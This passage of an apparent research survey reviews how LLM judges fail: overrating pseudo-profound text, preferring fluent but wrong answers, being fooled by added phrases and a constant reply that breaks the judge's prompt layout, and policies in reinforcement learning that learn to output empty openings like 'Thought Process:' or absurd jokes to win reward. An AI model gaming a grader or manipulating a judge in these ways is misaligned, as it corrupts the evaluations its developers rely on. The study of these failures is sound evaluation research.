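The good result for whole systems therefore calls for caution, because Chhun and colleagues established the judge's agreement with people on older, weaker systems. They then relied on that result to have Beluga-13B score stories by newer language models. The best model averaged 4.08, against 3.42 for the human stories. In *Art or Artifice?*, by contrast, experts ranked the New Yorker story first 89% of the time, although New Yorker fiction sets a higher standard than stories from Reddit.

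The story-by-story figure is more relevant to nonsense because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning act on the score for each answer, whereas a leaderboard averages over many answers. Chhun and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet rely on LLMs to evaluate an individual story.

The AI judges in Chhun's study were consistent, though a consistent judge can still repeat the same mistake. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Beluga-13B's repeated marks scored 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the criterion, compared with 0.28 to 0.56 between different human raters. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) says the early studies of GPT-4 and similar judges did not establish whether smaller models, which people can run on their own computers, are as reliable. In Chhun's study, the smaller Beluga-13B matched the human raters better than ChatGPT did.

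### Profound-sounding nonsense

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on 30 "pseudo-profound" statements, which are grammatical and impressive-sounding but meaningless, like BABEL's essays. One was "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." For comparison, the study also used ten motivational statements and ten mundane ones. All 50 came from a 2015 psychology experiment in which 198 people had rated them from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound").

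Six models rated the statements on the same scale: GPT-4, Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B and two versions of Llama 2 13B. The researchers ran each test 20 times and tried ten prompts. They also made 60 new pseudo-profound statements, half by the original method and half by swapping words between the original statements. The ratings for old and new statements did not differ, so they probably did not just reflect text about the originals in the models' training data.

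With the original instructions, the pseudo-profound statements received an average rating of 3.70, compared with 2.56 from people. The 3.70 is probably GPT-4's, since the paper gives detailed statistics only for that model. Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any rating below 3 as a judgement that a statement is not profound. However, 2 on the scale meant "somewhat profound" and 3 meant "fairly profound", so people also gave the meaningless statements some credit.

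GPT-4 nevertheless ranked the three types of statement in the same order as people did, with mundane statements lowest, pseudo-profound ones in the middle and motivational ones highest. It rated all three types higher than people did, by about the same amount, so its higher ratings were not specific to nonsense. A uniform increase matters most when a text has to reach a fixed score, because it cancels out when two texts are compared.

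Among the other models, Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the pseudo-profound statements, and both versions of Llama 2 overrated them more than the other types. This kind of error does not cancel out when two texts are compared, because it narrows the gap between the ratings of nonsense and sensible text. Tk-Instruct underrated everything, including the motivational statements, so its low ratings for nonsense are not evidence that it could distinguish nonsense from sensible text.

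Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before rating made no significant difference, but showing it one or three examples with ratings did. Its ratings for pseudo-profound statements fell to about the human level, while its ratings for the other types hardly changed. GPT-4 may therefore have been able to tell the types apart without examples, but not to match where people would put them on the scale. The examples had much less effect on the other models.

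Developers had trained one of the two versions of Llama 2 with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that version rated every type of statement as more profound than the other did. One pair of models is weak evidence that the training caused the difference. Developers have since replaced all six models, and Heilig's tests, which began in August 2025, gave newer GPT models longer and more literary nonsense.

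### Factual errors against bad grammar

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) tested how judges weigh different faults against each other. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then corrected the results by hand. Some answers were false in ways that fluent prose could disguise, though none was empty. Some versions contained minor factual errors, such as invented names or wrong numbers, and others contained major ones. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Other versions were accurate but contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each version came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50.

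The judges were GPT-4, Claude-1, 377 crowd workers and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. They compared the versions in pairs, in both orders. This made 5,280 comparisons, although the experts did only 200. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. Every version started at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred.

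| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct but short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
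| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Wu and Aji conclude that judges treat factual errors more leniently than short answers or bad grammar. Their table supports this for some judges and some errors. GPT-4 rated a full-length answer with several minor errors 110 points above a short correct one, equivalent to winning about 65% of comparisons. It also rated an answer with major errors 90 points above one with grammatical mistakes, equivalent to winning about 63%. But it rated the short correct answer far above the one with major errors. Claude-1's ratings followed the same pattern.

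Crowd workers leaned the same way and rated an answer with major errors above a short correct one, but their ratings barely differed between versions. The experts only partly shared this preference. They rated the ungrammatical answer 1108 and the one with major errors 892. They rated only the answer with a single minor error above both the ungrammatical answer and the short correct one.

GPT-4's written explanations show that it sometimes noticed major errors and still preferred the longer answer. This may be partly because the prompt listed "level of detail" among the criteria. When Wu and Aji had GPT-4 compare accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, its ratings for accuracy were more sensible. The short correct answer got 1158, the ungrammatical one 1018 and the one with major errors 794. Separate questions did not noticeably improve the crowd workers' judgements.

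Wu and Aji also measured agreement between the groups of judges with Cohen's kappa. It was 0.51 between GPT-4 and Claude-1, but only 0.08 to 0.14 for every other pair. The two LLMs came from different companies, yet they agreed with each other far more than either agreed with people, so a second LLM judge's agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Zheng and colleagues had reported 85% agreement, but Wu and Aji point out that this figure excludes ties and inconsistent verdicts, which their own figures include. With those included, agreement in the earlier study was around 60%.

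Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) later automated tests of this kind in *Justice or Prejudice?*, checking six judges, including the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for 12 biases. In some of the tests, another model alters an answer without changing whether it is correct, for example by lengthening it or adding an invented book as a source. The researchers then count how often the judge's verdict stays the same. The more advanced judges did well overall, but significant biases remained on some tasks.

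### Phrases that raise the mark

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, looked for short phrases that would raise the mark of almost any text, a more extreme trick than the padding and invented sources an ordinary writer might use. Their main judge was FlanT5-xl, a small model with 3 billion parameters. It marked machine-written summaries and conversational replies before and after the researchers added a four-word phrase to each. The phrase differed between tasks and grading formats, but every text within a given task and format got the same one.

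| What the judge assessed | Direct scoring, 1–5 | Pairwise comparison, chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency with the source | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57.1% |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 53.9% |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54.1% |

Each direct score was an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Adding a phrase raised nearly every text to first place among its competitors, but in pairwise comparison it gave only a slight advantage.

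Raina and colleagues offer an intuitive explanation. In direct scoring, the judge sees only one text, and the phrase works if it makes that text unfamiliar to the judge in a way that happens to make a high score likely. In pairwise comparison, the judge also sees an ordinary text, and fewer phrases work because the phrase must make the altered text win regardless of what the other text is.

FlanT5-xl was also a better judge of summaries when it compared them, which might have made it harder to fool. Its correlation with human marks for overall quality was 0.55 in pairwise comparison and 0.25 in direct scoring. But for the conversational replies, the correlations were almost the same (0.39 and 0.36) and direct scoring was still much easier to manipulate, so the format itself seems to have made a difference.

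The researchers then tried the direct-scoring phrases on three larger judges, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Some phrases worked very well, especially when the judges scored the continuity of conversational replies. The results for summaries were mixed, and the stronger judges were harder to fool about overall quality than about a single property. The researchers did not try the pairwise phrases on the larger judges because those phrases had little effect on the small one. Their advice to prefer pairwise comparison is therefore based only on results from FlanT5-xl.

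### One reply for every question

Later in 2024, a team led by a different Zheng made pairwise comparison fail with a much stronger judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. They tested it on three leaderboards, using the GPT-4 version GPT-4-1106-Preview as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model or from the judge model itself. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10.

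| Leaderboard | Questions | Constant reply | Best verified model, before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 80 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figure is a win rate adjusted for length, so that models cannot gain by writing longer answers. The constant reply had no content, but it was short, and the adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

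However, GPT-4 did not rate every irrelevant reply highly. The researchers first tried constant replies containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating, which won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful reply took advantage of how a judge receives its instructions, the question and the answers as one continuous text. It disrupted the layout separating these parts, so the judge could not identify what it was supposed to compare. This did not depend on the question, so the same reply could work on hundreds of leaderboard questions without the researchers needing to see them in advance.

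The judge had, in effect, stopped assessing the answer, so the result is poor evidence that GPT-4 preferred empty text. But anyone who saw only the leaderboard would have taken the null model for one of the best chatbots available, and a training process that used the same scores as rewards would have given its reply a high reward.

Stronger judges were not always harder to fool. An earlier version of the reply, written by hand, won 76.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge, after adjustment for length. With two Llama 3 models as judges, it won only 2.9% and 0.4%. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were less affected because they were worse at following instructions, including misplaced ones. Versions adapted to the Llama models still won about 95%. In the padding test, by contrast, GPT-4 was much harder to fool than the other models.

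Researchers have since tested many more attacks of this kind. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) covers 15 attacks and eight defences, and varies the judge's prompt. None of the model families among its ten judges resisted attacks uniformly well, although standard attacks had limited effect on one judging system, PAI-Judge. In all this work, people set out to defeat a judge. The experiments did not test whether a model would find such text on its own, simply because it earned a high reward.

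## Models learn to earn rewards with empty or garbled text, 2025

The four-word phrases and constant replies of 2024 came from people trying to defeat a judge. In 2025, a language model learned a reply of this kind during training, though nobody was looking for one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model, which was being trained to answer questions, learned to write only "Thought Process:" instead.

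### The run that collapsed

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It trained on 30,000 questions and wrote four answers to each. The judge, a much larger model from the same family called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared every answer with a reference answer. The policy earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted the answer and 0 if not.

During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and to another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." Eleven similar openings made up 2% of the replies. The judge accepted about 90% of these replies as correct.

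The policy probably found this with little exploration. Models often begin a solution with such a phrase, so a few of the many thousands of samples may well have stopped right after it. Once the judge accepted one, training made such answers more likely. Learning to output a stock opening that earns the reward on 90% of questions is also much easier than learning to solve them.

The run penalized drift from the original model, with a weight of 0.01. Suppose the original model would have given the bare opening once in a million answers. A policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so its penalty is about 0.14. If its acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90%, its average reward rises by 0.40. The penalty can therefore fail to prevent this even when no reward is higher than 1. Only the weight comes from the run, and the calculation ignores a rescaling of the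 rewards that the researchers applied.

Zhao and colleagues plot only this run and a healthy one, so it is unclear how often training collapses in this way. They then tested whether other judges had the same fault.

### Ten empty replies

A judge with a reference answer should easily catch empty replies. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response from the model being trained, and outputs YES or NO. Developers could use a fixed program instead, but such programs often fail to recognise the same answer written in a different form. On VerifyBench, a public test of answer checking, a rule-based checker for mathematics was right 67% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-4o.

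Zhao and colleagues prompted general-purpose judges to compare only the final answers, and to output NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". A colon contains no final answer, so any YES to one is a mistake under these instructions.

They tried ten replies. Four contained no words: a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". The questions came from five collections. Multi-subject RLVR (6,000 questions) and NaturalReasoning (5,000) cover many fields, while GSM8K (1,319) has primary-school arithmetic, MATH (5,000) has harder school mathematics, and AIME (933) has problems from a difficult American competition. Here are the false positive rates, averaged over the ten replies, with each judge's worst single result in the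 last column:

| Judge | Multi-subject | NaturalReasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 57.7% |
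| o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 37.3% |
| General-Verifier | 4.6% | 6.1% | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 87.0% |
| Omni-Judge | 19.6% | 16.1% | 8.5% | 23.4% | 3.7% | 54.1% |

Developers trained the last two models specifically to check answers, and Zhao and colleagues ran them with their own prompts. Even so, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" as the solution to 87% of the AIME problems.

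A blank space fooled GPT-4o on 35.9% of GSM8K problems, and a colon fooled it on 24.4%. The first figure is the basis for the paper's claim that punctuation alone fooled GPT-4o up to 35% of the time. Words worked better than punctuation on GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for more than half of the GSM8K problems.

Claude Sonnet 4's results vary most by subject. It never accepted a blank space on the multi-subject questions but accepted one on 57.7% of the MATH problems. A developer who tested it only on general knowledge would have thought it nearly immune.

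As with the essay scorers, measuring agreement with people on ordinary answers does not reveal the problem. Five of the researchers marked 500 answers, and kappa with their majority verdict was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.81 for Llama 3 70B. These are high figures for two judges that accepted empty replies most of the time, but the 500 answers came from a model that was trying to answer the questions.

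Phrases similar to the original ten replies can also fool AI judges. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones that a language model represents similarly to three of the ten, including "Thought process:". They tried six of the close matches on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step." fooled it on 50% of the GSM8K problems, and "mental process" on 16%. A filter that blocked only the original ten would have missed these phrases.

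### Larger judges and judges that reason

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, which range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest false positive rate, but only because it was a poor judge that agreed with human verdicts barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.10). The rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues recommend mid-sized judges based on this pattern, although it comes from one model family. Llama 3 was unsafe at both sizes, accepting 77% of empty replies overall at 8 billion parameters and 81% at 70 billion.

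The researchers suggest that the largest judges solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the response they should be checking. If the two match, the judge outputs YES, whatever the response was. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, which left the judge with nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 54.0% to zero on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be another cause there.

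The idea also implies that a judge should accept more empty replies on problems it can solve. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 fit this, accepting them less often on the competition problems than on primary-school arithmetic. Claude accepted them more often on the competition problems, and Llama 3 70B accepted over 83% on all three sets of mathematics problems, including the ones it was least likely to solve. The explanation may well be right for only some judges.

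Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts had no consistent effect. The researchers tested the two changes together, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Qwen2.5-72B's rate on the multi-subject questions fell from 51% to 5%, and Llama 3 8B's rate on AIME fell from 82% to about 8%. But on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 13% to 88% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 88% to 96%. The increases on GSM8K, which tests easy arithmetic, would make sense if the judges used the reasoning to work out the answers themselves.

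### Master-RM

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues propose training a judge on examples of the failure. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response, and a YES or NO from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They then had GPT-4o-mini answer 20,000 of the questions step by step, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labelled it NO. A typical one reads "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. None of the ten test replies was among these sentences.

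Two Qwen2.5 models trained on the combined set, Master-RM-7B and Master-RM-32B, had false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.8%, averaged over all ten replies and all five collections. Their highest single rates were 2.9% and 5.4%, both on NaturalReasoning. On ordinary answers, Master-RM-7B agreed with human verdicts with a kappa of 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, so it had not simply learned to output NO.

An earlier judge, Multi-sub RM, is the same 7-billion-parameter model trained on the original 160,000 examples alone, without the added truncated answers. Before any of this training, the model accepted 12.6% of the empty replies. Multi-sub RM accepted 1.1%, with a worst result of 11.5%, and Master-RM-7B accepted 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training in checking answers and the specialised prompt that both judges use, while the truncated answers removed most of the remaining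 errors. The labels for the ordinary training came from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which seems to label real answers well even though it accepts two-thirds of empty replies.

These rates are for fixed replies, but a policy in training would keep producing new ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the end of an answer, where phrases that imply checking or second thoughts may have a similar effect.

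### When there is no reference answer

Cutting an answer short and labelling it NO works only when the question has a right answer, which requests for stories and jokes do not. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked, in remarks reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison, how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. Karpathy added that a policy soon learns to game a reward model, and that nobody had yet convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks.

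Chinese developers published the most detail about what they tried next. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's V3 model judged each answer to an open-ended question several times and took the majority verdict. Voting raised its score on RewardBench, a test of such judgements, from 87.0 to 89.6, but it can't correct mistakes the model repeats in every verdict.

For its successor, R1, DeepSeek graded mathematics and code with fixed rules instead of learned graders, because the developers had found that policies exploit learned graders in long training runs. For other tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that graded helpfulness and was trained on pairs of answers compared by V3. V3 compared each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs on which its preference was clear. They also balanced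 the lengths of the winning and losing answers. They used this reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage, because they found that more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy finds shortcuts to a high reward.

The final stage raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3, while its results in mathematics and coding changed much less. Both benchmarks use an LLM judge, and V3 had compared the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The scores don't show whether R1's answers got better, came closer to what LLM judges like, or both. A few months earlier, giving the same reply to every prompt had scored more than 80% on both benchmarks.

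Guo and colleagues say that it is hard to build a dependable reward for some tasks, such as writing. For these tasks, they used examples from human annotators and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Limiting the steps is in effect early stopping, which the over-optimisation curves support.

### The funniest joke, according to GPT-4.1

*Generating the funniest joke with RL (according to GPT-4.1)* describes a training run that was not stopped early. Qwen3-8B wrote jokes, GPT-4.1 scored them, and the group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) algorithm trained Qwen on the scores. The experiment used the service of RunRL, a start-up that sells reinforcement learning to other companies. In *Launch HN*, a discussion of RunRL's public launch, a member of its staff cites the joke experiment as an example of a task that an LLM can judge.

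GRPO has the policy write several outputs for the same prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group. As Guo and colleagues define it, output i gets an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average of the group's scores)/(standard deviation of the group's scores)

and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that three jokes get 6 out of 10 and a fourth gets 7. The fourth has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 10, the advantage of the fourth is again about 1.73. So the judge doesn't need to think much of absurd jokes for training to favour them. It only has to give them slightly more than their neighbours, and to do it consistently.

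The experimenter tried three versions of the reward:

| What GPT-4.1 had to score | What Qwen learned to write |
|---|---|
| How funny the joke is, from 1 to 5 | Well-known jokes, repeated endlessly |
| Humour and originality, under a detailed rubric | Absurdities, often with a "bonus joke" at the end |
| Humour alone, with originality in mind | Jokes about deals with the devil, then a long absurd story |

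The first reward produced recognisable jokes. Under the second, a bonus line about a tiny alien spaceship helped one entry score 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality, and the best entry scored 20 points in total. The experimenter decided that the rubric overweighted originality and wrote a third version. The reward rose again, to a maximum of 9 out of 10. One of the two jokes that tied for the top score was about a timeshare in hell. Because GPT-4.1 seemed to score jokes about the devil swindling people very highly, the experimenter went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained again for a few hours.

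The story that won that last run is about a cat and a laser pointer. The cat speaks, somebody is fired, a portal opens to a "Realm of Snacks", mice form a union, and the narrator accidentally sends a message on LinkedIn. Qwen had written in its reasoning, which GPT-4.1 never received, that it was aiming for something absurd and oddly profound, although no prompt had asked for either.

The rise in reward was measured, but the judgment that the jokes were bad is the opinion of the experimenter and several readers. It's hard to disagree with them, but nobody had a panel rate the jokes or had GPT-4.1 score a set of good human jokes for comparison. Each sentence in the cat story makes sense but has no connection to the others, so the story isn't gibberish. It is closer to an essay with shuffled paragraphs than to the passage about the cryptographic hash.

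Readers ran small tests of their own in the comments. One asked Claude 3.7 to rate the cat joke and got 6 out of 10, with a muddled explanation of why it was funny. The same reader then told Claude that many jokes would follow, some good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty. Claude gave the joke a 3 and called it "a collection of random thoughts rather than a cohesive joke". When a second reader tried to repeat this, Claude again called the joke disjointed but gave it a 7. In 2023, GPT-4 had similarly identified major factual errors in an answer and still preferred it.

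Another reader got o4-mini to write a joke whose punchline is that the narrator had been looking for family history in a sourdough starter. The reader could not understand the joke. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke of all time on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly lower. This test covers just one pair of jokes, but it is the only direct comparison with a joke that people are known to like.

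A reversed version of the experiment rewarded the writer for being unfunny. After training, Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning wrote a question about a coffee bean at a school dance, followed by a long string of repeated garbled syllables. The judge, o4-mini, gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness, which was a fair score for gibberish.

*OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* reports a partial repeat of the original experiment, with o4-mini writing jokes on 300 AI-related topics. The reward multiplied a score for humour by a score for relevance to the topic. The jokes turned into lists. In one, a laptop convenes a "Kantian tribunal", indicts a toaster and unionises the household appliances. The experimenter suspects that the relevance score caused this, because a joke that mentions many things related to the topic scores as highly relevant. But the reward rose only a little during training,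 so o4-mini may have written much the same jokes beforehand. The original experiment is better evidence that training changed the jokes, because its reward rose clearly.

### Kimi K2 and its rubrics

Large developers have adopted the same basic arrangement, with more precautions. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a "self-critic reward" for creative writing and open-ended questions. The model writes several responses to a prompt, then compares them in pairs under a set of rubrics to produce a ranking, which is used as the reward.

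The report prints three core rubrics: one for clear, concise responses that stay on the user's question, one for natural, engaged and coherent conversation, and one for an objective tone without flattery. Moonshot's staff wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of prompt. Two more rules are specifically meant to prevent reward hacking. A response must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. Moonshot presumably added the second rule because responses that did this had won comparisons, or seemed likely to.

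To stop the critic from drifting, Moonshot kept training it during the run on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Moonshot hoped that a critic that got better at recognising a correct proof would also get better at judging a story. It asserts that this transfer happens but reports no experiment that isolates it, and it isn't obvious that training on mathematics would teach a critic to notice an empty metaphor.

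*Kimi K2* describes one side effect of its rules, which penalise disclaimers and hedging and reward a single clear answer. The critic may favour responses that sound confident even where the matter is uncertain, so the model may overstate its certainty. This is a case of a surface cue raising a score, but it concerns advice and explanation. The limitations section doesn't mention ornate or meaningless prose. None of the printed rubrics includes a check that a passage of fiction makes sense, unless the word "coherence" in the conversation rubric counts.

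Most of the evidence that K2 writes well comes from another model's ratings. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0, an LLM judge gave it a win rate of 85.0%, compared with 54.5% on the difficult general prompts. On 17 July 2025, K2 also ranked fifth on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard after more than 3,000 blind votes by people, but these covered whatever the voters asked. The votes make it very unlikely that K2's training had collapsed into nonsense, but they don't show whether its fiction improved or only came to suit LLM judges.

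Hobbyists and researchers have since used the method. *jokegen2-1t-rl* is a later version of K2 that its developer trained to write jokes, with Qwen3-8B as the grader. The rubrics reward specific detail, a turn, brevity and commitment to the premise. They also forbid signs of laughter, a surface cue of humour, because the developer writes that the model otherwise learns to add something like "lmao" and a skull emoji to everything.

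Work from 2026 tries to improve the reward. Lange (2026), in *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, trains a model to write cartoon captions and comic headlines, using reward models built from human preferences and a score based on an information-theoretic account of humour. The system in *AMARIS* (2026) revises rubrics during training. An LLM reads the policy's outputs, looks for problems such as keyword stuffing, flattery or padding, and decides whether the rubric needs a patch or a higher standard. The checking LLM can miss the same flaws as the LLM that gives the marks.

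### One style from two companies

Fiction that AI companies released in early 2025 gave critics a different kind of evidence. R1 came out in January, and in March OpenAI shared a story by an unreleased model it had trained for creative writing. The prompt, which Mills reprints in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction*, was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." The narrator begins by admitting that the story "comes with instructions", and soon describes constraints "humming like a server farm at midnight".

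The blogger nostalgebraist noticed that R1's stories and OpenAI's had the same habits. The blogger's essay, *Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, uses the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy image that catches the reader's attention at once. Scott Alexander's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (2026) quotes several examples. OpenAI's model wrote of "emotions dyed and draped over sentences". In another story, a jar of someone's laughter shatters and pools on the floorboards "like liquid amber". The stories repeatedly join something abstract to something one can touch or see. Another critic, Coagulopath, counts perhaps 20 or 30 recurring images, including shadows, echoes, whispers, voids and heartbeats.

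Such sentences usually have some meaning. Alexander concedes that the line about draped emotions more or less means something, and finds it grating mainly because a similar line appears every few sentences. Like the cryptographic-hash passage, though, these sentences rely on striking words where writing would normally rely on sense.

One guess about the cause is that both companies optimised naively for "literary quality", and that their models separately learned the simplest features to produce that a grader mistakes for it. Alexander thinks both models were probably trained on the ratings of people with little literary background, and that a small model optimised to impress such readers learned a few easy tricks.

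DeepSeek's own account of R1 fits this poorly in two respects. The preferences behind its helpfulness reward came from V3, a language model, rather than human raters. R1 was also not small for early 2025, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. If a reward did shape R1's fiction, it at least partly reflected a language model's preferences. That would make the case more relevant to LLM judges, but the reward model was trained on general questions, and nobody has shown that it preferred eyeball kicks.

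The shared style may have other explanations. In a comment on Mills's essay, Coagulopath suspects that OpenAI reproduced R1's published training method, which would give the style a single origin. He reports that R1, given OpenAI's prompt, wrote nearly the same story, in which a language model writes about a language model writing. He also points out that nearly every developer trains on text from ChatGPT, which spreads stock names and phrases from model to model. Mills adds that the prompt was about the most predictable one possible, and that the first story he got from DeepSeek's model was also about grief. Two similar stories from such a prompt are weak evidence about training.

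Readers noticed the resemblance and quoted passages that anyone can check, but they gave no counts and had no comparison group. The proposed cause is a guess. Outsiders can't test the part about OpenAI's model because OpenAI has not published how it trained it. DeepSeek could test the part about R1 by giving the same story prompts to the versions from before and after those last 400 training steps, then counting how often jars of laughter appear in each set of stories.

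## The pseudo-literary nonsense experiments, August 2025 to March 2026

Critics of R1 and of OpenAI's story-writing model guessed that training had rewarded whatever a grader mistook for literary quality. Christoph Heilig made a similar accusation against GPT-5 in a blog post in August 2025, the month OpenAI released it. Unlike those critics, he also gave language models nonsense to rate.

Heilig is a biblical scholar. His entry in the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek, a German online catalogue, is titled *Christoph Heilig* and lists a book on whether Paul's letters contain a hidden subtext against the Roman Empire and another on Paul as a storyteller. Both subjects, like GPT-5's fiction, raise the question of how much meaning is in a text and how much its readers supply.

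### GPT-5's fiction

Heilig claimed that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 to write text that other LLMs rate highly, rather than text that people find coherent. This can be right only if GPT-5's fiction contains nonsense, LLMs overrate that sort of nonsense, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 on grades that rewarded it. A rating test provides evidence only about the second condition. Outsiders can't check the third because OpenAI has not published the rewards it used for GPT-5's fiction.

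Like Heilig, a user on OpenAI's developer forum found the fiction odd. In a post titled *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, the user credits GPT-5-thinking with interesting plot decisions but complains that its prose turns into "light nonsense". The user blames the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the system chooses each word. At temperature T, the system raises each possible word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one word is ten times as likely as another at T = 1, it is about three times as likely at T = 2 and a hundred times as likely at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the system always chooses the most likely word.

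The user switched to GPT-5-chat and set its temperature to 0, and most of the problems went away. This counts somewhat against Heilig's claim. If training had rewarded nonsense, nonsense would have become the model's most likely output and should still appear at temperature 0. Nonsense that appears only at higher temperatures looks more like an accident of sampling. But the comparison is loose, because the user changed the model and the temperature together, and GPT-5-chat would not generate more than a few paragraphs.

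*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides some measurements. The study had several models write stories from the same 20 premises. GPT-5's sentences averaged about 12 words and GPT-4o's about 19. The study also measured how predictable each story's wording was to a third model, Llama 3.1 70B, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability Llama assigned to each token based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. GPT-5's stories averaged 16.3 and GPT-4o's 9.5, so a typical token in GPT-5's stories had a probability of about 6%, compared with about 11% in GPT-4o's.

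GPT-5 therefore wrote in shorter sentences with more surprising words, which fits the complaints. It would also fit a good writer who avoids clichés, because perplexity doesn't distinguish a fresh image from a meaningless one. Perplexity also matches the complaints only loosely. Stories by DeepSeek's R1 had a perplexity of 8.9, higher than V3's 5.1 but lower than GPT-4o's, even though R1 was the model that critics attacked for its jars of laughter.

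### From a wet street to the end of the world

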